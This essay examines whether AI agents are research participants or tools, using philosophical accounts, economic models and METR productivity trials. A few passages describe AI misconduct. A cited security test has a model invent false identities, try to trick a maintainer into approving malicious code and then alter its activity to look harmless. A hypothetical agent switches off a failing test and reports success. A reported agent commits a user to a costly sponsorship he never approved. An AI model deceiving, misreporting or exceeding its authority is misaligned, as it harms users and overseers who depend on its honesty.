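# Do AI Systems Participate in Research and Engineering, or Only Extend What People Can Do?

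## Tools, assistants and agents in research work

Scientists and engineers have used computers for decades to do work that they specify in advance. The user of a statistics program supplies the data, chooses what kind of line to fit, and decides what the line means. An AI agent starts from a goal instead. A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a climate simulation gives the wrong temperature, and minutes or hours later it returns an explanation, a repaired program and test results, without the researcher having chosen any of the steps in between. Some people who work with these systems describe them as colleagues and others as instruments, though they often agree about what the systems do.

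### How an agent works

Nearly every current agent runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as code that runs correctly. On its own, the model can only respond to a request with text, code or reasoning, which it produces one fragment at a time. It cannot open a file or run the code it has written.

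In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, sorts the AI systems scientists use by their role in the work. Specialised systems do a single task, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shape of a protein. Assistants are language models that respond to one request at a time, such as a question about the literature or a paragraph to proofread. Agents take a larger objective, break it into parts and work through many steps. A last group combines such software with laboratory robots. Jedlička regards assistants and agents as points on a continuum, since some products sold as assistants, such as ChatGPT's Deep Research, already behave much like agents.

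A layer of ordinary software, which engineers call a scaffold, turns a model into an agent. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes and adds the output to the model's input text. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether the side effects in a drug trial vary with age. The model first writes a plan, then a short script to load the trial data. The scaffold runs the script, which fails because a column has an unexpected name. The scaffold returns the error message to the model, which corrects the script. The new script prints a table showing only eleven patients over seventy, so the model revises its plan and merges two age groups. After perhaps thirty such rounds, it writes a report.

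Designers can restrict this loop. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe SPARK, a system from Cologne in which a language model proposed features of tissue images that might matter for diagnosis and wrote code to measure them. Each piece of code first ran on ten small test images. If it failed, a second agent received the error message and could revise the code up to three times. The model could build its ideas only from a few cell types and tissue regions taken from pathologists' annotations.

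A person can step in at any stage, by setting the goal and limiting what the agent may touch, correcting it halfway, or rejecting its final report. How often people need to do so varies with the task. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

At the other extreme is a case that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 states that the points where a certain function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again.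 For a day and a half, Claude then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of scripts, tested conjectures numerically against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments.

The attempt on the hypothesis failed, but it produced a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Claude went through 54 papers to check that the result was new, wrote it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which two of Anthropic's mathematicians then did. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". This account comes from Anthropic, which also published the transcripts. The proof relies heavily on earlier research, combining recent work by several number theorists with a paper Enrico Bombieri wrote in 2000.

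### The six phases of research

Sumner's case covers only part of what research involves. The research group Epoch AI looked for a fuller list in O\*NET, the database economists use to break American jobs into tasks, but found its entries too vague to be useful. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list for companies that build AI models, with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

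One project can illustrate all six. A team notices that its language model makes mistakes in arithmetic.

- **Decide:** the team settles whether the problem deserves a month of its time.
- **Design:** someone suggests that extra training on worked sums would help, and specifies an experiment to test the idea.
- **Build:** the team writes the training code and assembles the sums.
- **Run:** the training goes ahead on a cluster of machines, and somebody watches it and restarts it when a machine fails.
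- **Analyze:** the team works out whether the mistakes became rarer and whether the model got worse at anything else.
- **Communicate:** a memo tells the rest of the company what happened.

The scheme fits other fields loosely. A biologist would put most bench work under "run", while a mathematician may find it hard to separate designing a proof from building it.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. At 2, the AI assists while a person leads most of the work. At 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction while a person still makes the decisions. At 4, it leads and a person supervises, and at 5 it works alone. The ratings are the group's own estimates, which it calls quite subjective. "Collaborates" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, since it describes a share of the labor and doesn't imply a common purpose.

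### Two ways of checking

Arguments about what AI contributes depend on knowing whether its output is right and whether it helped. Mathematics has an unusually good tool for checking whether output is right, the proof checker. A proof in a journal leaves out steps that the author expects a trained reader to fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a programming language, most often Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Until recently, people wrote formal proofs slowly and by hand. Alex Kontorovich, who designed a plan for formalizing the prime number theorem, told the Simons Foundation in *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers with a few free weekend hours would volunteer to fill in single pieces.

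People using a proof checker need only establish that the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean, since the checker would also pass a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, when the Lean community examined a proof of the full hypothesis in November 2026, it therefore confirmed that the theorem in the files matched the original hypothesis. It also confirmed that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions, and rechecked the reasoning with several independently written checkers.

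The best way to measure whether an AI helps people with their work is a randomized trial. Suppose a company finds that programmers who use an AI finish more tasks than those who do not. The AI may be the reason, or the most energetic programmers may have been the first to try it, which is called a selection effect. A trial removes this effect by assigning the AI at random, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. If programmers with the AI then take eight hours on average and the others take ten, the estimated effect is a saving of two hours. Chance still causes some error in the estimate, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people.

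Researchers can also randomize tasks instead of people, so that the same programmer does some with the AI and some without. This yields more information from a small group, but what someone learns on one task may carry over to the next. The results of either kind of trial are established only for the people and software tested, and the software changes within months. Both kinds also measure output, so they can show that teams with an AI produce better proposals but not who had the idea that made them better.

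### AI ability in December 2026

Agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate against task length, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The people who set the times start without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so a two-hour task may take less time for someone who knows it.

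Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The margin of error for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and its staff members Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The strongest models can now complete tasks of about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

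The same update included work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that six recent models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work and that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

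Progress has been much faster in mathematics, where a checker can settle whether a result is correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts the results from May to November 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and in October it released 706 results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

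### Colleague or instrument

Jedlička concludes that AI is already "a significant participant" in research, because a scientist may now only define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it, while the knowledge and the creative steps come from elsewhere. Companies that sell these systems use similar language. OpenAI (2026) quotes its vice president for science, Kevin Weil, calling AI "a scientific collaborator".

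Lotz and Wenzel take the opposite view, that "AI and agents are tools", but they describe nearly the same division of labor, with researchers moving from execution to steering and review. They argue that the value of AI-assisted work lies in checking it, because an unchecked output is not yet a result. Since a program cannot bear responsibility, they consider the author to be the person who decided what to delegate and how to review it. They add that no criterion fixed in advance can determine which problems are worth solving. The two sides therefore differ less over the facts than over whether doing research means having the ideas or choosing the question and taking responsibility for the result. The argument from checking is weakest in mathematics, where Lean does most of the checking, but it still partly applies because people had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the right one.

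Whether an AI participates in research or only extends what people can do affects who gets credit. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge as saying that he steered the search towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to give him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes giving an AI substantive credit if there is evidence that it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, produced the central interpretation, and made a contribution without which the discovery would probably not have happened.

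Whether an AI system is treated as a tool, an assistant or an agent also affects who must check its work. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that every paper name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. Such verification is difficult. Lotz and Wenzel point out that a complex agent's logs are too long for anyone to read, that a model's explanation of its output does not reliably show how that output was produced, and that people tend to accept an automated system's decisions with little scrutiny.

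Reliance is the slowest of these effects to appear. A laboratory that treats its agents as instruments will expect its staff to be able to do the analysis themselves, if more slowly, while one that treats them as colleagues may stop teaching it, as a team does with skills another member has. According to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), the risk is greatest for researchers early in their careers, whose scientific judgment is still forming. Lotz and Wenzel connect this to checking, because someone who has never designed an analysis cannot tell whether an agent has done one properly.

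## Ways to tell a participant from a tool

A human colleague usually thinks for herself, shares the project's aim, contributes ideas, and does work the others have no time for. Because these features nearly always come together in people, nobody has to decide which of them makes her a participant. An AI agent can have some without the rest, so whether it counts as a participant depends on which feature one picks. Philosophers have mostly written about independent thinking and shared aims. Some scientists would look only at what the system contributed, and economists have a way to work out whether output would continue without the person.

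### Extending a person

The contrast between extending people and working with them goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later founded the US defense office that funded much early computing research. He wrote that the operators of past machines supplied the initiative, direction, integration and criterion of success, while the mechanical parts extended first the arm and then the eye, an arrangement he called "mechanically extended man", borrowing the phrase. He hoped instead for a partnership like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would search, calculate and plot in between. As evidence, he cited a 1957 record of his own working hours, which showed that he spent about 85% of his "thinking"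 time getting into a position to think. He once spent hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

Licklider also described an arrangement that is easy to mistake for partnership. In some large automated systems, the remaining people did only the jobs that engineers had been unable to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". The description fits some current work with agents fairly well. Jarred Sumner told Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and then mostly typed variants of "keep going", so he supplied the initiative but little of the direction or integration.

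Licklider's division of labor is dated as a test because agents now propose hypotheses, a task he reserved for people. He partly expected this, conceding that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of its functions and guessing that the period of partnership might last 10 years or 500. His four items are still useful when considered separately, because a person can keep setting the goals and criteria after giving up the rest.

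In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further and argue that a device can be part of its user's thinking. They argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head still counts when part of it happens outside. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. On Clark and Chalmers's view, a mathematician who works on paper thinks with the paper rather than getting help from it, and the result is hers.

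"The Extended Mind," by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that objects outside the body can be part of a person's thinking under certain conditions. Its example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers count an address in the notebook as one of Otto's beliefs because he consults the notebook constantly, can easily find the address, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted it when he wrote it down, though they are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. A calculator that an engineer always carries comes close to meeting the other conditions. An agent's report does not, because its reader has never seen the contents before and would be unwise to accept them automatically. When Levent Alpöge reports that Claude went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics in their proof, it is hard to describe that part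 as Alpöge's thinking.

Using the extended mind to show that AI is only an extension raises another difficulty. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can play the notebook's role, and mention an interdependent couple, a secretary, an accountant and a collaborator. If a human collaborator can be part of somebody's extended mind and still be a collaborator, so could an AI.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, objects that the relationship between people and devices is asymmetric. In an exchange with Clark, *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?* (Collins, Clark and Shrager, 2008), he disputes Clark's image of the mind "dovetailing" with its tools. The two sides of a dovetail joint fit each other, but Collins can adapt to his computer while it cannot adapt to him, and whenever something goes wrong between them, he has to repair it. Clark accepts the asymmetry but denies that it matters.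 He replies that his relationship to his visual cortex is also asymmetric, since he would still be the same person without it, yet it does part of his thinking while it works. Someone whose memory begins to fail also has to find ways around the problem, and nobody concludes that the memory was never part of the mind.

Clark's reply successfully defends his claim that a device can be part of the machinery of a person's thought. Collins's point still counts against calling the device a partner, because a partner who misunderstands a request helps to correct the misunderstanding. Agents now do some of this, as when the model in the drug-trial example corrected its own script after an error message. But if the model had misunderstood which side effects the researcher cared about, the script would have run without an error message, and she would have had to notice the mistake herself. So the asymmetry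 Collins described has shrunk for errors that a computer can detect, but it remains for many errors about what a person wanted.

### Acting together

Two strangers on a crowded sidewalk respond to each other's movements without walking together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman explains what more joint action requires, building it out of ordinary individual plans. In his main example, two people each intend that they travel to Boston together. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they adjust to each other on the way. Other things being equal, each will stick to the trip if and only if the other does. All of this is out in the open, so each can know it about the other.

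Bratman does not require people traveling together to have the same reasons for going, or to owe each other anything. He says that musicians who insist they have no obligations to one another could still play in a string quartet. An AI's inability to make a promise, or to care about the result for its own sake, therefore doesn't settle whether it is a participant.

The hardest condition to judge is whether each party intends the joint activity. Bratman describes intentions by their role in planning. An intention to go to Boston raises the problem of how to get there and rules out buying a ticket to Paris. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent's written plan plays much the same role, since it leads the agent to look for a way to convert the old date format and rules out steps that would break the billing program.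 If that role is all there is to an intention, the agent has something like an intention to move the records. But Bratman's travelers intend that they do it together, and it is doubtful whether even the programmer has an intention of that kind, since she would probably be just as pleased if a ready-made script did the job. The agent's plan may mention her only as somebody who has to approve certain steps.

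Whether the plans interlock depends on the agent's conduct. When a test of the new database fails, the agent can repair the code, or it can switch off the test and report success. Switching it off would bypass the programmer's purpose, much as the traveler with the car trunk bypasses his companion's. Mutual adjustment is the easiest condition for agents to meet. If the programmer renames a column halfway through, the agent can read the change and revise the remaining steps, and she may delay a planned update until the agent has finished.

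The commitment criterion is mostly unmet. If the agent breaks down, the programmer starts another one, so her intention never depended on this agent's. The agent, for its part, will go on converting records after she loses interest, unless she stops it. Bratman gives several reasons why one traveler's intention might depend on the other's, including that the trip is no fun alone and that neither could manage it alone. Only the inability to manage alone could apply to the programmer, and it would make her intention depend on having some agent, not this one in particular. The openness criterion is half met. She can read the plan and the log, although Lotz and Wenzel observe that an agent's logs are often too long to read and its explanations are unreliable. The agent has only what she typed and what it can infer from her files.

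Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies Bratman's conditions to the legal question of who should pay when an agent causes harm, and concludes that agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Agents adjust, split a goal into steps and remember the conversation, so users relax their supervision as they would with a competent partner, but in Yao's view current systems form no intentions about a "we". In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man and the agent had a common goal, but he had never agreed to the means. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, in which the person controls every step, from joint planning and from drift, in which the agent changes its own subgoals without checking with the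 user. These labels apply to stages of the work, so the same agent can be a tool at one stage and a planning partner at another.

Failing Bratman's conditions is only weak evidence that a contributor is not a participant, because he offers them as sufficient for acting together and says that other arrangements might also be enough. Many human contributors would fail them too, such as a statistician hired to run one analysis for a hospital who never learns what the study is for.

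Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue against using the word "collaboration" for commercial products. Collaborators, they say, have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, and both can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. A machine may choose its means largely independently, but at least one human, not necessarily the user, always chooses its ends. They describe workplace AI as an extension of capital, not of labor, because an employer will usually own and operate the AI that its staff call a co-worker. On this argument, calling the AI a collaborator does harm because it can hide from employees whose interests the system serves.

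The point about hidden interests is persuasive whatever one thinks about minds. The point about ends is weaker, because a junior chemist at a drug company also works toward ends that somebody else chose. Unlike a tool, she can object, resign, or answer for what she did. "Means" can also cover a wide range of actions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several false identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It was pursuing the goal of the exercise throughout, so these were all choices of means.

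Others reply that an AI can do a collaborator's job without being one in the full sense. Yan (2025), writing about classrooms in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, accepts that an AI may never share intentions or experiences with a student but argues that designers can still make it an effective "functional collaborator". Yan's scale runs from an instrument that draws whatever graph a student requests, through a proactive assistant and a co-learner, to a peer. A 2004 list by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues makes this idea more specific. Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, reviews the list's ten requirements for a machine "team player", most of which concern conduct that an outsider could observe. They include behaving predictably, accepting redirection, reporting status and intentions, and negotiating goals. Stefik judged in April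 2024 that AI systems fell short. The database agent would now satisfy at least the requirements about redirection and status. The requirement to negotiate goals is harder to satisfy, because an agent that accepts every goal it is given does not negotiate.

The functional reply is adequate for explaining why a team with an AI produced better work, since only the system's conduct could have affected the result. It is less adequate when the work goes wrong, because people then want to know who had committed to the project and who will answer for it. Even an agent that behaved exactly like a committed partner doesn't give them anyone to hold responsible.

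### Contributing what a person would get credit for

Xiao-Liang Qi, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, judges AI by its contribution to the work rather than by its intentions. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026) expects AI to enter research in stages. It first gains access to the software and instruments that researchers use, then takes over routine tasks, as a beginning student would. It becomes a collaborator when its contribution to a project is comparable to that of a graduate student co-author. Until then, AI speeds up tasks that people have formulated, and afterwards it affects the direction and content of the discovery. Qi calls this standard a new kind of Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation.

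Scientists could apply this standard without agreeing on anything about minds. They could, for example, remove the names from a project's records and ask experienced researchers which contributors had earned a place among the authors. The standard also treats people and machines alike. Qi expects machines to pass because language models pick up know-how that papers leave out, such as how to debug an experiment or tell an error from a discovery. In 2008, Collins thought machines lacked this know-how, because people acquire it by growing up in a community, which no machine then built or conceived could do. Language models do not grow up in a community either, but they learn from an enormous written record of many communities, which is closer to what Collins asked for than anything he had seen by then.

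Graduate student co-authorship is an inconsistent standard because students become co-authors for very different amounts of work. Qi's list of routine work that AI should take over first includes reviewing the literature, debugging instruments, taking measurements and cleaning data, and in many laboratories a student who did these tasks would be a co-author. The same system could therefore count as a tool in one department and a collaborator in another. Qi acknowledges that the threshold may differ between disciplines, but it may differ just as much within them.

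A participant must earn credit through its choices. Being indispensable is not enough, since many discoveries would have been impossible without a telescope, and a telescope makes no choices. The criteria in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* are a better test than indispensability alone, because they also require a participant to contribute the essential ideas.

A student's authorship of a paper depends on more than her contribution. She can also defend the result at a conference, correct it five years later, and use what she learned in her next project. Journals and patent offices have their own rules about who may be an author or an inventor, which need not follow Qi's standard.

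### Output with and without people

Economists can avoid the question of what an AI is by calculating how much output remains when the people leave. Suppose people work L hours, and each hour yields one unit of output without AI. If AI makes each hour A times as productive, output is A × L. If machines instead do the same work alongside people, adding the equivalent of M hours, output is L + M. When the people leave, L is zero, so output is zero in the first case and M in the second.

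Suppose people work ten hours and produce one unit per hour. An AI that triples their productivity raises output to 3 × 10 = 30 units, and agents that supply 20 hours' worth of work raise it to 10 + 20 = 30. A manager who sees only the total cannot tell the two cases apart. If the people stop working, output in the first case falls to zero, while the agents still produce 20 units.

The value of one more person differs as well, and a firm can estimate that without sending anybody home. In the example, an extra human hour adds 3 units when AI multiplies labor and 1 unit when it stands beside it. The gap matters more if returns diminish, meaning that each additional hour yields less than the last, as when a laboratory has a limited stock of good problems. Suppose output is the square root of the total effective hours:

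- **No AI:** 100 human hours give √100 = 10 units, and one more hour adds about 0.05.
- **Every hour four times as productive:** output is √400 = 20, and one more human hour adds about 0.10.
- **Agents supply 300 hours' worth:** output is √(100 + 300) = 20 again, but one more human hour adds only about 0.025.

Both kinds of AI double output. Extension also doubles what an additional hour of human work is worth, and automation halves it.

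This test detects automation, which is not quite the same as participation. A power loom keeps making cloth after the weaver has left, but nobody thinks it took part in designing the cloth. The result also depends on what counts as the work. An agent that writes a program unaided passes if the work is writing the program, but fails if the work includes deciding that the company needed one.

Most projects mix the two forms, because AI speeds up some tasks and people do the rest at their old pace. Let s be the share of the project's original time that went on the tasks AI can speed up, and let k be the factor by which it speeds them up. Those tasks now take s/k of the original time, and the others still take 1 − s, so

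speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If AI does 80 hours' worth of tasks in a 100-hour project ten times as fast, then s = 0.8 and k = 10. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 remain, and the project takes 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. With k = 100, it takes 20.8 hours, a speed-up of 4.8. The speed-up cannot exceed 5 however large k becomes, because the 20 hours of human work remain. Extending the AI to more of the tasks raises this limit. With s = 0.9 and k = 10, the project takes 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. With s = 0.85, Licklider's figure for preparatory work, the ceiling would be about 6.7.

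Checking lowers these figures. If somebody has to spend 12 hours examining what the AI produced, the 28-hour project takes 40 hours and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.5. With that much checking, even an infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to about 3.1. The formula also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, but a team whose simulations now take almost no time may run a thousand instead of ten and get a better answer rather than a faster one.

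Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, build the distinction into a model of how firms organize skilled work. People in the model differ in knowledge, z, which ranges from 0 to 1. Every job brings a problem of random difficulty in the same range. A person whose knowledge exceeds the difficulty solves the problem and produces one unit of output, so z is also the share of problems she can solve alone. Workers who get stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", and each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

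Suppose that h is one half and that the workers can solve half of their problems. Each worker then takes up a quarter of the solver's time, so one solver can support four. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the five people together produce 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units. Working separately, they would produce 2.9.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge, and assume computing power is plentiful compared with human time. They compare autonomous and non-autonomous AI. An autonomous AI can do whatever a person of equal knowledge can, including working alone, working under a human solver and advising human workers. A non-autonomous AI can only advise.

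When the AI is autonomous, the most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise through a large staff of cheap agents, as long as asking for help doesn't take too much time and some problems remain beyond the AI. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose, since firms can rent an exact substitute for them. The effect on the least knowledgeable people depends on how good the AI is. A weak AI competes with them for routine work and draws the best human solvers away to supervise agents, which leaves them with poorer advisers. Above a certain level of ability, the AI helps them, partly because it can give them good advice itself.

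The least knowledgeable people gain more from an AI that can only advise than from an autonomous one, while people near the top do better with an autonomous one. Total output is lower with the advisory AI because some of the computing power stands idle. For example, if people are spread evenly over the range of knowledge, h is one half, and the AI solves 85% of problems, a person who can solve nothing alone earns about 0.36 of a unit without AI and 0.43 with an autonomous AI. With an AI that can only advise, she earns 0.85, because agents that cannot work alone have no other use and their advice is free. A person who can solve everything earns about 1.58 without AI and 2 with an autonomous one.

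Ide and Talamàs use this difference to reconcile two sets of findings. Several experiments with AI assistants, including one in customer support, found the largest gains among the least skilled workers. But after ChatGPT appeared, job advertisements for entry-level office work fell, while those for executives rose. Ide and Talamàs attribute the experimental results to an AI that advises and the change in advertisements to a weak autonomous one. The findings fit their model but hardly test it, since other things also affect hiring.

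Ide and Talamàs's least realistic assumption is that knowledge lies on a single scale, so an AI that can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis, yet in the same month METR reported that models had not designed a single test its researchers found useful. No single value of z describes both results. Ide and Talamàs also take the supply of problems as given, so workers and agents in their model pursue opportunities that nobody has to find.

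### Six questions to ask of a case

These accounts can lead to opposite verdicts on the same piece of work. A graduate student who had produced the theorem that Claude found for Sumner would certainly have earned authorship, although Claude and Sumner met few of Bratman's conditions. The following questions separate the issues, and each bears mainly on one or two of the accounts.

1. Who chose the problem? This tests for extension in Licklider's sense, in which the person supplies the initiative, and it applies the claim by Evans, Robbins and Bryson that a human being always sets the ends. The economic model has nothing to offer here. The answer may differ for parts of a project, since Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis but not the weaker theorem that came out of the attempt.

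2. Who had the decisive idea? This is the contribution standard, without the uncertainty about what graduate students do. An idea is decisive if the result depended on it and a competent specialist would not have supplied it as a matter of routine. Answering usually requires the prompts and logs, because people's memories of who thought of what are unreliable.

3. What could each side have done alone? Here the two production formulas apply. If the person would have finished anyway, only later, the AI extended her work. If the AI would have finished without her, it automated the work. If neither could have finished alone, the case is closest to ordinary teamwork. A good answer needs a comparison, such as the experiment in which Procter & Gamble put an AI in a teammate's place.

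4. Who could check the result? The question takes up Collins's objection that the person has to do the repairs, and it also bears on the bottleneck formula, because checking adds hours that a faster AI cannot remove. Where a proof checker does the work, the asymmetry shrinks and the ceiling rises. Where only specialists can judge the result, their time sets the pace.

5. Who is credited, and who is answerable? Credit belongs to the contribution account and answerability to the dispute over shared activity, and they can go to different parties. Answering for something in law does not require being human. Fourie points out that a corporation can own property, enter contracts and face a lawsuit in its own name. No comparable arrangement exists for an AI model, so people or companies remain answerable for its work, however large its share.

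6. What is lost if the AI is withdrawn? Clark and Chalmers note that removing the external part of an extended mind reduces a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. In the example of the ten human hours, output falls from 30 units to 10 whether the AI multiplied labor or stood beside it, so the immediate loss cannot show which it was. The figure of 10 also assumes that people can still do what they could do before. If three-tenths of their skill has faded in the meantime, they will produce 7.

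## Experienced programmers working with and without AI

METR has run two randomized trials of how AI affects open-source software developers. In the first, AI tools from early 2025 slowed developers down. The second did not produce an estimate that METR trusts, mainly because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

### The slowdown in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. Every developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers had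 already defined the task, they could not make it smaller or easier after learning whether they could use AI on it.

Between February and June 2025, the developers worked on 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours and earned $150 an hour.

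The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, was 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were by chance slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that.

The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time. After the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%, but their tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers who read a description of the trial were further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38%. The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, since their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the time they went on to spend, both with and without AI.

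To see where the time went, the researchers labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the difference on writing instructions, waiting for answers, reviewing them, and doing nothing visible on the screen. The researchers then considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

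- The developers expected too much of the AI, which probably led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that it had little to add, and it slowed them most on the tasks they knew best.
- It did worse in large, complicated projects.
- It was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
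- It lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as how a project's maintainers like things done.

The last of these qualifies Qi's expectation that language models will pick up a field's unwritten know-how from the written record. A model can learn from millions of public projects how programmers generally work, but the habits of one project may be unwritten and known only to a few maintainers.

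Becker and colleagues had too few tasks to test the explanations one by one and call this part of their analysis speculative. They found little sign that cheating or outdated models had caused the result. Nine explanations remained unresolved. One was that AI led people to do more than the task required, since developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when allowed to use it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why slower work felt faster. But in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison quotes Nate Rush, one of the researchers, as saying that the trial does not fully address why the gap exists. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, attributes it partly to the inexperience with AI of the developers, only 44% of whom had used Cursor before.

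The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people working on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that newer models might reverse it, and that developers starting a small project or joining an unfamiliar one might already be gaining a lot.

### Why METR distrusts its second trial

In August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with the same design and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026, covering 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so based on these results alone, AI might have made no difference.

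METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

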